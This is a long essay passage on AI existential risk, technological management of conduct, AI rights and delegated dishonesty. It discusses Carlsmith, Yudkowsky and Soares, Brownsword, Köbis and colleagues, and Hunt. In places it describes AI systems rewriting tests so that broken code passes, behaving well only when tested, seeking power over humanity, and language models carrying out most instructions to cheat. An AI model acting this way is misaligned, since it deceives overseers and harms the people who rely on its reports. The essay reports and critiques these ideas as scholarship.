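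The argument also needs an account of what people would lose. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's people but humanity can eventually recover, and existential if humanity can't. Because permanence matters more than the number of deaths by this standard, a war that killed a billion people might be only catastrophic, while a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it killed very few.

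Bostrom counts a posthuman future as part of humanity's potential. Posner, however, says in a passage of *Catastrophe* reproduced on Stafforini's website that changing people into "near-gods" could count as a form of extinction. He remarks that we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us. Estimating the probability of such a change would not settle whether it should count as an achievement or as extinction.

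### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the argument about misaligned machines into a probability calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021. The paper concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of how power works. Each probability below assumes that everything listed before it has come true.

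| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
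| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

These figures are now out of date. Companies compete fiercely to sell systems that plan and carry out software tasks lasting a day or more, so there is much less doubt than in 2021 about whether people could build such machines or would want to. Treating those two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%.

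Carlsmith never claimed to have measured anything. He said that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about. People who reviewed the report put their own numbers on the premises, and their totals ran from far below 1% to well over half. A reader should therefore not treat 5% as a finding. The premises are more useful than the total, because they let people see where they disagree. Lowering the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 10% cuts the total to 1.3%. Raising that chance and the chance of a permanent loss of power to 80% each takes it to about 21%. (Other scholars have since looked for assumptions that the premises leave unstated.)

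An author can make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into a long enough chain of steps. Six steps at 80% each, for example, multiply to only 26%. Readers also find it hard to suppose that the earlier steps have happened. If they are still picturing today's world when they judge whether machines could take power from everybody, they will name too low a number. The chain also omits other routes to the same end, and Carlsmith says he left out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. He tried to check for such effects by restating the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

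Other versions of the argument rely on much smaller probabilities. In 2013 Bostrom took ten thousand trillion as a cautious estimate of how many people could live on earth in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, 100 million lives. This reasoning makes almost any project worthwhile if somebody can tell a story connecting it with extinction, and nobody can measure whether a project has reduced the risk by so little. Posner avoided the problem by giving future generations little weight, but this can lead to results that seem just as hard to accept. Stone quotes his example that, at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

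The expected-loss argument about AI doesn't need a tiny probability or a vast future population. A 5% chance that everyone now alive will die is an expected loss of about 400 million lives, even without counting future people. But the argument then depends on the 5% estimate, which is the least trustworthy number in the calculation.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and what tests can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky once hoped engineers could build Friendly AI, but by 2025 he thought they were nowhere near it. That year, he and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue by analogy instead of multiplying probabilities, comparing their forecast to the prediction that a beginner will lose to a chess champion, which anyone can make without knowing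 the moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers now grow AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without knowing what the numbers mean. The system may end up pursuing something other than what its makers rewarded. Evolution, for example, rewarded people's ancestors for having descendants, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence would therefore probably have strange goals, and would use the planet's energy and matter for them instead of for human life. It would win any conflict, and nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

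The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can miss its target, but not the claim that it must miss fatally. Engineers inspect their systems and correct them many times, which evolution did not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that corrections made to a weak system may fail once it is strong enough to resist them. This is possible but difficult to test safely. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, rightly object that not understanding a system does not prove it has a strategy of its own. Their other objection, that no existing system could improve itself, has dated quickly because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

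Some of the earlier steps can be tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into separate claims, so that evidence for one isn't mistaken for evidence for all. It distinguishes the claim that systems will develop goals at odds with human ones from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them.

The behaviour of existing systems bears mostly on the first of these claims. Grey and Segerie describe specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their intention, and say that early examples already exist. A system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. This fits Carlsmith's worry about systems that are misaligned but attractive to use, since a customer who sees only the passed tests will be pleased with the system.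 Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The 2023 review lists a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while people were testing it and badly at other times.

Companies might use other AI systems to catch such cheating. This could block the step in Carlsmith's chain from some systems misbehaving to a large-scale loss of control, but only if the systems don't all fail together.

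Examples of cheating make one early premise more believable, but they don't show how likely a machine is to take power from people. A system that fakes a result to pass a task has not tried to escape human control, and may have no aim beyond the task. No rate of cheating could show whether people would lose power permanently, or whether this would be as bad as extinction, so the final premises remain about as believable as before.

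### Losing influence without a disaster

The arguments so far all imagine a system that does something terrible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without any such event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind. Risse feared that rich people might then neglect the rest, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually even the rich and powerful would no longer be in charge.

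The losses would make one another worse. People who earned less would have less influence over politicians, who would then have less reason to protect human jobs. Culture could change in the same way, as AI systems produced more of what people read and watched and so shaped what they wanted. All this could happen without any system disobeying anyone. The argument is close to that of Butler's scholar in *Erewhon*, but adds that states and cultures might face the same competition as factories. Both are end-of-humanity arguments about a way of being, not about the species. Bostrom's definition counts such a loss as an existential catastrophe if nobody could reverse it.

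The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Her scenario combines manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, lost jobs and lost trust, and eventually ends in collapse. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy might instead keep growing after it had stopped depending on people.

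Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, that both scenarios leave out how people would respond. He says they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat society as passive. Yet English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Those who lose work this time are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Responses may also differ by country, since the European Union's labour protections might soften a shock that led to riots elsewhere. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change its course, perhaps long before the technology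 arrives.

Jedlička is right that a forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts, and Carlsmith's table has the same gap, since it has no row for people taking fright and stopping. But resistance can fail, as the machine-breakers' did, and Jedlička admits that its direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect revolts to achieve less in future, because a government whose police and army are machines does not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire. Jedlička notes this assumption but doesn't show that it is wrong. He also says that an uprising could fail and strengthen the existing order, and that people who have grown attached to AI companions may take the machines' side. His critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the alternatives are safe.

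### Rights that would make peace rational

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, assume that some capable AI systems will be misaligned. As a legal response, they propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They would grant these rights for the sake of human beings, whereas Risse thought that machines might one day deserve rights.

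They model the situation as a game between people and an AI system with different goals. Under present law the system is property, so people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and it has nothing it could keep by behaving well. Each side can attack or hold back. People attack by shutting the system down, and the system attacks by disabling humanity. The numbers here only illustrate the structure, and the human payoff comes first.

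| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI system face a prisoner's dilemma. People do better by attacking whether the system holds back (a payoff of 5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the system, so both attack and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Trade changes the payoffs if the system can sell its work and keep what it earns. Suppose that each year of peace is then worth 3 to each side. Ten years of peace are worth 30, while an attack still brings a single gain of 5 and ends the trade. Each side now does best by not attacking, as long as it expects the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would achieve little because it wouldn't give either side anything to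 gain from the other. Small exchanges over many years would give both sides something to gain, and courts already enforce contracts for non-human parties such as companies.

Peace is still not guaranteed in the new game. A side that expects an attack should attack first, so peace depends on trust at the start. Victor Frankenstein faced a similar problem, since he could bargain with the creature he knew but not with a companion who did not yet exist. Similarly, every new AI model would be a new party to the agreement.

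People must also have something to sell. A surgeon gains by hiring a secretary even if she types faster than he does, because it frees her time for surgery, and a superior machine might gain by leaving some work to people. But farmers soon gave up their horses once tractors were cheap, because a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed and pasture. If people used more land and energy than their work was worth to the machines, trade would no longer give the machines a reason to stay at peace with them.

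The proposal also makes the gradual danger worse. If machines were allowed to keep their earnings, they might come to own most of the economy without violence, because they never sleep and can copy themselves. Governments could tax or cap their wealth, but the more a government took, the less a machine would gain by remaining peaceful.

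## Legal theorists on machines that remove moral choice, 2005 to 2026

Salib and Goldstein hope that giving machines legal rights will make them behave. Since 2005, Roger Brownsword has worried about machines that would control people's conduct so effectively that the law would have little left to do. In the future he describes, nobody need be killed and crime might almost vanish. But he fears that people would deserve no credit for leaving one another in peace, because they would be unable to do otherwise.

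### What a lock does to a rule

Brownsword calls this technological management, which means controlling conduct by making some acts impossible instead of forbidding them with rules. In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, the legal philosopher William Lucy retells Brownsword's example of the drones that closed Gatwick Airport in 2018. Pilots said that the exclusion zones around airfields were too small and that the police did too little to enforce them, and the government changed the law. Engineers could instead write software that stops drones from flying near airfields. Brownsword (2019), in *Law, Technology and Society*, considers what follows if regulators rely more on such measures and less on rules.

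Supermarkets lose trolleys because some customers wheel them home. A manager can put up a sign asking people not to, or threaten them with a fine. A customer who reads the sign may leave the trolley for the next shopper and carry her bags home, or she may ignore it. If the manager instead buys trolleys whose wheels lock at the edge of the car park, every trolley stays. The considerate customer then behaves exactly like the selfish one, and neither shows the shop any respect by leaving the trolley, because neither could have taken it.

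Brownsword's argument generalises from cases like this.

1. Law tells people what they ought to do and leaves them able to disobey, so they have to decide whether to comply.
2. Some comply because they think it right, and not only from fear of punishment. Brownsword holds that people express their dignity when they freely do the right thing for the right reason.
3. A moral community is a group whose members hold one another to obligations and try to do right for its own sake. Its members need to develop this ability, and they need occasions to use it.
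4. Technological management tells people only what they can do. Where nobody can do wrong, nobody shows respect for others by refraining.
5. If regulators manage enough of life in this way, adults fall out of practice and children may never start. People would live together safely but would no longer be a moral community.

Losing the chance to steal a trolley does not make anyone a worse person, so the argument depends on the word "enough" in its last step. Lucy makes that step more plausible by comparing agency to playing the piano, which people get better or worse at depending on how much they practise.

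A car that nobody can drive dangerously is a harder case. Lucy mentions cars that cannot exceed the speed limit, and engineers might add brakes that act before the driver sees a child and an ignition that will not start for a drunk driver. Slowing down outside a school is one of the most common things people do for strangers, and drivers of such cars would no longer choose to do it. But the cars will save some children's lives, and those children's parents are unlikely to regret that drivers get less practice in looking out for strangers.

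A driverless car may also stop people from doing right. Brownsword suggests that passengers should be able to override it to help a stranger or rush a sick person to hospital. He even considers letting them override a setting that minimises deaths, so that they keep the choice to do wrong, though he admits that this looks like "a hostage to fortune". The hospital case is much more persuasive. Engineers can't foresee every emergency, which would be a good reason for an override even if facing temptation never made anyone a better person.

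He does not require a human to decide at the moment of a crash. If a community has debated what a car should do when somebody must die, and engineers have followed its answer, then people have already made the moral judgement. Moving this choice from the driver to public debate works well for those who take part, but their grandchildren will inherit a setting they never discussed.

### Alex and the chaplain

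Brownsword had already applied the argument to violent crime, where it is least comfortable to make. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) begins with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which Dr Brodsky uses aversion therapy to cure a teenage thug called Alex. The chaplain protests that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". Brodsky answers that he is concerned only with cutting down crime.

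The chaplain in *A Clockwork Orange* would say that a person does better to choose wrong than to do right through conditioning. Brownsword rejects this because Alex's victims have to be alive to lead moral lives. He accepts the milder claim that it is better to choose right for the right reason than to do right through conditioning. Hardly anybody would deny that, but it doesn't help regulators decide what to do about a person who keeps choosing wrong, which is the case they have to deal with.

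The paper compares two imaginary communities. On the East coast, citizens help to make the rules and then decide whether to obey them. On the West coast, well-meaning regulators design wrongdoing out, and citizens do neither. (The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig had used the same labels for law made in Washington and software written in Silicon Valley.) Brownsword looks for something in between and finds a problem with each compromise:

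- Regulators could use technology only to catch offenders. But if everyone is certain to be caught, people will obey out of prudence, and moral reasons will have little left to do. Nor does catching a murderer help the person he has killed.
- They could make only the gravest crimes impossible. This protects victims, but it takes moral choice away exactly where it matters most and leaves people to prove their virtue on minor mischief.
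- They could protect the victim and leave the attacker free. Brownsword imagines a light armour that nobody can remove, so that Alex feels he has hit a brick wall. But if Alex can't hurt anyone, it is less clear that he is doing wrong, or that he could learn anything by stopping.

The armour may be a better idea than he allows. If a man fires at his neighbour, not knowing that somebody has unloaded the gun, he has still done something terrible, and courts convict people of attempted murder for such acts. The difficulty arises only once Alex knows about the armour, because he then knows that his punches can't hurt anyone.

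Brownsword says he has reached no decisive conclusion, and he makes a concession that weakens his case. He thinks that if the people of the East coast became so good that crime almost disappeared, they would stop worrying about morality and get on with their lives. A community of thoroughly decent people would therefore give its members little practice in resisting temptation, and nobody would call that the end of morality. It would still differ from the West coast because its citizens argue about the rules and know what it would be to break them.

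### The conditions that regulators must protect

By 2017 Brownsword had a more general answer to how far regulators may go. He argued that they must protect the conditions for existence, agency and moral agency, which he calls the commons. He defines agency as people's ability to choose their own ends, work out how to reach them, make and follow rules, and form a sense of who they are. He says that if machines enslaved humanity and kept a few well-fed specimens in a zoo, the conditions for existence would remain but those for agency would be gone.

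Brownsword thinks these conditions are neutral between rival moral views, since people need them to hold and argue for any view. He therefore argues that regulators should reject any use of smart machines that would compromise these conditions, even if it emerges from democratic debate. This resembles the role Habermas gives to species ethics, but Brownsword relies on what people need in order to act and doesn't ask whether they were born or designed.

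But the three conditions can conflict, as the safe car shows. Brownsword distinguishes two kinds of moralist who would settle the conflict differently. "Unrestricted" moralists want people to do right freely in everything, including in not killing one another. "Restricted" moralists accept a technological fix that protects life and agency, but want people to choose freely what they do with them. He does not settle the dispute, but asks whether the restricted view would leave enough room for moral life.

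Making the worst crimes impossible seems to leave a great deal of room for moral choice. No lock makes a man keep a promise, tell his wife the truth, visit a dull uncle or forgive his sister. Most people have never been seriously tempted to commit murder, and they learned to be considerate in other ways. Virtue may need much less temptation than the chaplain supposed. If so, governments can prevent the worst crimes without much moral loss, and the danger lies in managing the smaller choices through which people ordinarily practise virtue.

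Brownsword draws on Butler's *Erewhon* for its view of crime as well as its broken machines. The Erewhonians treat a crime as the result of misfortune before or after birth, and Brownsword asks whether that is so foolish. He cites a newspaper report of a test that could pick out three-year-olds likely to become criminals. Courts and police that relied on such predictions would manage people as risks and would have less reason to ask what those people had chosen to do.

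He imagines a John Doe who is barred from a plane by a machine. The other passengers can hardly object if Doe was going to bring the plane down, but the decision may have been based on what people like him have done. An English tribunal considered a milder case in 1991, when a credit agency was using the records of unrelated people, such as an applicant's predecessors at the same address. The tribunal accepted that this information helped to predict who would repay but still ruled that using it was unfair to the individual.

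Brownsword proposes international agencies to monitor how machine learning affects the commons, and national commissions to help each society agree on terms for accepting such machines. He thinks precaution is most justified when the commons itself is threatened.

### Locks, walls and new duties

Brownsword raises the most obvious objection himself. People have used locks and safes for centuries, and nobody thinks this destroyed morality. He replies that he is worried about concerted management by the state, whereas locks are isolated private measures. He adds that water goes gradually from cool to warm to hot, yet people aren't comfortable at every temperature.

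That is a fair reply, but it doesn't identify the point at which technology crowds out moral reasons, and he admits that nobody knows how to find it. An ordinary lock also differs from a perfect one, because a burglar can force it and a neighbour who notices an open window can still choose not to climb in. Ordinary locks leave people plenty of chances to be honest, and perhaps regulators should ask whether any new device does the same.

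Morality may also change without declining. Hopster and Maas (2023) argue in *The technology triad* that technology, law and values continually reshape one another. One of their examples is privacy, which digital markets had put under pressure and European data protection law then helped to redirect. Similarly, people who no longer drive may lose the habit of slowing down for children and acquire new duties about what they ask machines to do for them.

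### Who should judge

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, invented Diana, a character who has to face those new duties. Diana works in sales for a hotel group, and a digital assistant runs her house, car and office. Brownsword uses her example to ask what happens if she also lets the assistant settle her moral dilemmas. He doesn't mind if she uses it as a critical friend, but in his view, if she relies on it habitually, she has stopped judging for herself. Diana could disobey her assistant at any time, so her case is quite different from the trolley's. It is also more familiar, now that people bring their quarrels to chatbots.

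Hildebrandt's own argument is that law gives people a chance to object. Somebody has to interpret a written rule to apply it, and anyone harmed by the interpretation can argue that it is wrong. Suppose a landlord's software locks out any tenant whose rent is late. In court, a tenant could say that the landlord had refused her payment, or that the rule was never meant for a week when the banks were shut. But the software locks her out before anybody hears her. Hildebrandt's concern is that nobody had to listen to the tenant, whereas Brownsword would regret that she never chose to pay.

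Lucy also argues that people who live under different rules can't easily see that the law treats them as equals. Traditional law sets the same rules for everyone, a great advance on feudal law, which gave lords, serfs and clergy different rights. Some lawyers have proposed that computers should give each person instructions suited to his or her circumstances. Such instructions might be fairer in each case, but Lucy imagines protesters in the 2030s calling them "Feudalism 2.0". In a later article, *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) considers whether agency could survive and flourish under technological management.

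Joshua Davis, an American law professor, asks whether a machine could do the judging in the first place. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, grants that AI may come to describe the law, predict rulings and write persuasive arguments far better than any lawyer. He suggests that people would still have a place in law if three claims are true:

- Lawyers and judges have to make moral judgements. Ronald Dworkin, for example, thought that a judge must ask which reading of the law is best justified as well as which one fits earlier decisions. Even many theorists who think that law and morality are separate accept that judges need moral judgement when they apply the law.
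- Moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, that of somebody who experiences things and has to decide.
- Machines can't have such a point of view.

Davis presents this as the beginning of an argument, and the last claim is the least secure. Risse found no theory of mind that rules out machine minds, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine has a mind. But Davis had also given reasons that don't depend on consciousness. In *Law Without Mind* (2018), Davis considers a "robojudge" that predicts what human judges would think right. It would learn from past rulings, in which moral reasons are mixed with prejudice and self-interest, and it couldn't separate them without a moral judgement of its own. As robojudges replaced human judges, there would be fewer new human rulings to learn from, so the predictions would get worse. Law students learn from the same mixture, though Davis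 could answer that they bring their own sense of right and wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues that a machine's competence doesn't settle whether it should make a decision. He compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing a criminal. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program produced it, but a defendant has reason to care who passes sentence, even if a robot would be less biased. Tasioulas appeals to reciprocity among citizens, since a human judge lives under the same law, could one day be tried under it, and has to answer for the decision.

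This is persuasive for serious crimes, but less so for a parking fine, or for a defendant who would gladly be judged by a machine because he knows the local judge is harsh on people of his colour. Tasioulas accepts that societies must balance such values and that there may be no single best answer. He also cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI, so many people may already care less than he does about who decides.

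### Power that the law can't reach

Scott Veitch, a law professor in Hong Kong, rejects the assumption all these theorists share, that a society could control machines if it wanted to. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. When companies copy books and music from the internet to train their systems, they call it lawful and the copyright holders call it theft, but both sides are arguing about law. The distinction doesn't fit what the trained system later does on its own, because the system isn't a legal person and doesn't fear prison. Veitch compares applying law to it to reading a criminal statute to a horse. The system also has no loyalty to a party or a country, so dictators are no better placed than democracies to control it.

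But the law has long made owners pay for the damage their horses do. Lucy imagines courts using liability for animals as a starting point for deciding who should pay when a driverless car hurts somebody. Veitch's argument is much stronger where no owner can be found, as with programs that hold their own funds and run on a network that nobody controls. He also thinks it would be meaningless to make AI systems legal persons, which Salib and Goldstein propose. They could reply that a system doesn't need to feel fear to act differently when it has property to lose.

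He also disputes the contrast that Hildebrandt's followers draw between law and code. Nobody can ask a supreme court to rule that it has no authority to rule, so some of the law is as closed to argument as any program. Until the 1990s, English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence. That example partly weakens his argument, because the law did change. Veitch answers that bringing AI under control would mean giving up the legal foundations of capitalism, such as property and individual rights. This seems too strong, since governments have taxed, licensed and broken up companies without abolishing property.

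In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025), of Boston University, argue that AI damages the institutions that would have to control it. They say that courts, universities and the press keep their legitimacy by being transparent, cooperative and accountable, and survive because people inside them adapt them by taking intellectual risks and challenging how things are done. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview about the paper in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that Hartzog and Silbey find the design of AI systems itself incompatible with such institutions, so AI can harm them even when it isn't misused. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that without rules to limit AI, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

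"Incompatible" is hard to defend as a general claim. A court clerk who uses a program to find precedents does not weaken the court, as long as a judge reads them and signs the decision. The worry is more convincing where AI replaces the junior people who might have objected to an improper order. An office like that may run smoothly for years without outsiders noticing that nobody in it can refuse such an order.

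### Experiments on delegating dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments on what happens when people hand such tasks to machines. In the basic task, a participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six, so participants can earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to pass the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

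| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train it | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved much like the people in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out the lie. The dial exaggerates the effect a little, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who nudged it was counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

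In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. They did not ask the machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The difference was small when the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the earnings and people to declare 85.0%.

Human and machine agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Companies have since replaced the four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not describe current systems. A warning against dishonesty usually reduced cheating, and a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions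 worked best.

Hartzog and Silbey would expect an institution to lose human refusals when machines replace people. A clerk will sometimes refuse to help a dishonest manager. If the manager uses a compliant machine instead, cheating may increase even though nobody's character has changed.

The results are weak evidence of lasting moral decline. The dial was assigned at random, so the people who used it were probably no less honest to begin with than those who reported their own rolls. A different way of giving instructions changed their behavior within minutes, and a better one might change it back. The sums were a few cents, and nobody checked afterwards whether participants became less honest with their families or employers. In the experiments with written instructions, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, which doesn't suggest that they had lost interest in deciding.

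Other experiments have had different results. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compares how people acted towards a language model when another participant had chosen to hand it a decision and when it had taken over by chance. They were about equally generous, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation can make people more cooperative when they face a shared danger. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give instructions.

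These experiments do not test Brownsword's main claim, because everyone in them could still cheat. A better test would take drivers who have spent ten years in cars that cannot speed and observe how they drive ordinary cars past a school. If they slowed down as readily as other drivers, the lost practice would matter less than he fears.

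## Eileen Hunt's reply and the dispute over love, 2020 to 2026

Brownsword worries that people will lose the habit of considering one another if machines make it unnecessary. A similar worry applies to love, since people may find a program that always responds warmly easier company than a spouse whose moods vary. Eileen Hunt, a political theorist who reads *Frankenstein* as a book about failures of care, thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* (2020), published under the name Eileen Hunt Botting, she describes as myths three fears that run through recent political thought on AI and genetic engineering: that artificial forms of life will end the world, destroy nature or extinguish love.

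Her opponents include Habermas, Fukuyama and Sandel, along with the French novelist Michel Houellebecq. She answers them partly with novels and films, because she thinks science fiction lets people try out political possibilities before anyone has to live with them. Ed Finn, who reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology in 2021 under the title *How We Practice Hope*, admired her for taking Shelley as seriously as the philosophers. Publishers Weekly's review of *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* notes that Hunt treats Shelley's creature as an early example of both artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. This pairing is awkward because an argument that works for an engineered child may fail for a machine.

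### Hunt's answers to the three fears

Hunt's answer to the fear for the world starts from the claim that human beings are themselves a kind of artificial intelligence, because children learn to think with language, tools and stories that other people made. Artificial beings would then join a world of other artificial beings, and what they are like will depend a good deal on the culture their makers pass on. Hunt also points out that *Frankenstein* and even *The Last Man* end with some room for hope. She wants writers to follow Shelley and "craft problem-solving narratives that imbue hope rather than replicate fear".

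This is a good answer to people who think that made beings must be alien to us because they were made. It is a weak answer to people who reason from probabilities, because they fear what a powerful system might do, whatever its origins. Being shaped by human culture has not stopped soldiers from burning villages. A hopeful ending is also no evidence about the odds of ruin. Jonas recommended fear because it shows people what they want to protect. Hunt could plausibly reply that people who expect only ruin have little reason to look after what they make, but a hopeful person still needs to know how likely ruin is. Finn thinks Hunt "lands in the right place", but he suspects that writers turn to armchair apocalypses partly because they are more fun than climate change or nuclear war.

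Hunt replies that nature was never fixed. People have always remade their surroundings and themselves, so there is no untouched human nature for engineers to destroy. She moves quickly to what makers owe the people they make. Her examples include *Gattaca*, a 1997 film in which employers turn away anyone whose parents left their genes to chance, and Nnedi Okorafor's novel *The Book of Phoenix*, about a woman whom a company grew in a laboratory.

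But something that changes constantly can still be lost, as a forest that has burned and regrown for ten thousand years is lost when it is paved over for a car park. Habermas objected to one person irreversibly deciding what another will be like. He never said that human nature was fixed, at least on the reading that defends him best.

Hunt's stronger point against Habermas concerns the children themselves. She proposes political rights for genetically modified children, a few of whom are already alive. The argument that their origins may leave them unable to feel like anyone's equal doesn't help them, and a bully could use it against them. Habermas would surely grant them every right that other children have. He and Hunt can agree about how to treat the twins born in China and still disagree about whether anyone should make more children like them, which a charter of rights does not settle.

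Hunt's answer to the fear that AI threatens love draws on the philosopher Baruch Spinoza and the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. She recommends loving "virtually", which Finn takes to mean loving unconditionally. Nobody fully knows another person's mind, and people who love each other accept this. A difference in origin is then one more obstacle to love, and not obviously the greatest.

Hunt's answer seems right for designed children, since adoptive parents love children who came to them in all sorts of ways. The gap is different with machines, because a man who wrongly believes his chatbot has feelings may be in love with nobody, whereas a wife who misjudges her husband's feelings has misunderstood a real person. Hunt also addresses how generously people can love, but not whether they will go on loving one another once they have an easier option. Finn found this part of the book "a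 somewhat loveless affair".

### What makers owe

Hunt's account of duties comes from her reading of *Frankenstein*, which she explained in October 2025 on a radio programme, WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* She calls the novel a study of the dangers of child abuse, in which neglect and cruelty turn a creature who could have been good into a killer. She does not think Shelley was against science. Victor had a parent's duties because he, unlike the creature, had a say in how the creature came to exist and who would look after him. Hunt holds that people who produce children, whether organically or technologically, owe them surroundings in which they can grow up humanely.

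In the book she gathers these obligations into a Bureau of Rights and Duties of Artificial Creatures, using "bureau" to mean a chest of drawers rather than a government office. Finn explains it as a picture of the untidy way people take out moral beliefs and put them on. The top drawer holds social and ethical relations in the world at large. The lower drawers hold a right not to suffer abuse, a duty to care for others in need, and more ambitious items such as a duty not to discriminate against artificial life. Hunt counts human beings as artificial creatures too, so the rights are for everybody. The Mercatus Center's podcast introduction, *Eileen Hunt on Mary Shelley and the Ethics of AI*, describes her as asking listeners to think of themselves as artificial creatures before they consider what machines might deserve.

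Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights for a different purpose. They want machines to own property so that the machines have a reason to leave people alone. Hunt thinks a maker, like a father, owes care to his creature for its own sake, whether or not he gets peace in return.

A genetically modified baby can plainly be owed things, but it's much less clear that a learning machine can. A reviewer quoted by De Gruyter Brill observes that robots can match people in many things but not, so far, in consciousness. On the radio, Hunt praised a moment in Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* when the creature tells his maker that he is a someone and not a something. A chatbot can produce that sentence too, whether or not it is true. A right not to suffer abuse protects no one if the machine isn't conscious, but if it is, companies that copy, retrain and delete their systems every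 week have a great deal to answer for. Hunt's bureau covers what would follow in each case, but we would still have to find out whether the machine is conscious.

Hunt's view of the unfinished companion raises another difficulty. She calls Victor's tearing up of the second body "tyrannical and murderous", though she allows that he meant well by humanity. But the companion had never lived. If a maker wrongs a being by failing to finish it, then nobody who has started such a project may stop, which would be disastrous if the project turned out to be dangerous. Hunt may mean only that Victor was cruel to the creature, who watched him destroy the only companion it could hope for. That view is easier to accept, and it leaves a careful maker free to stop.

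### Whether good care is enough

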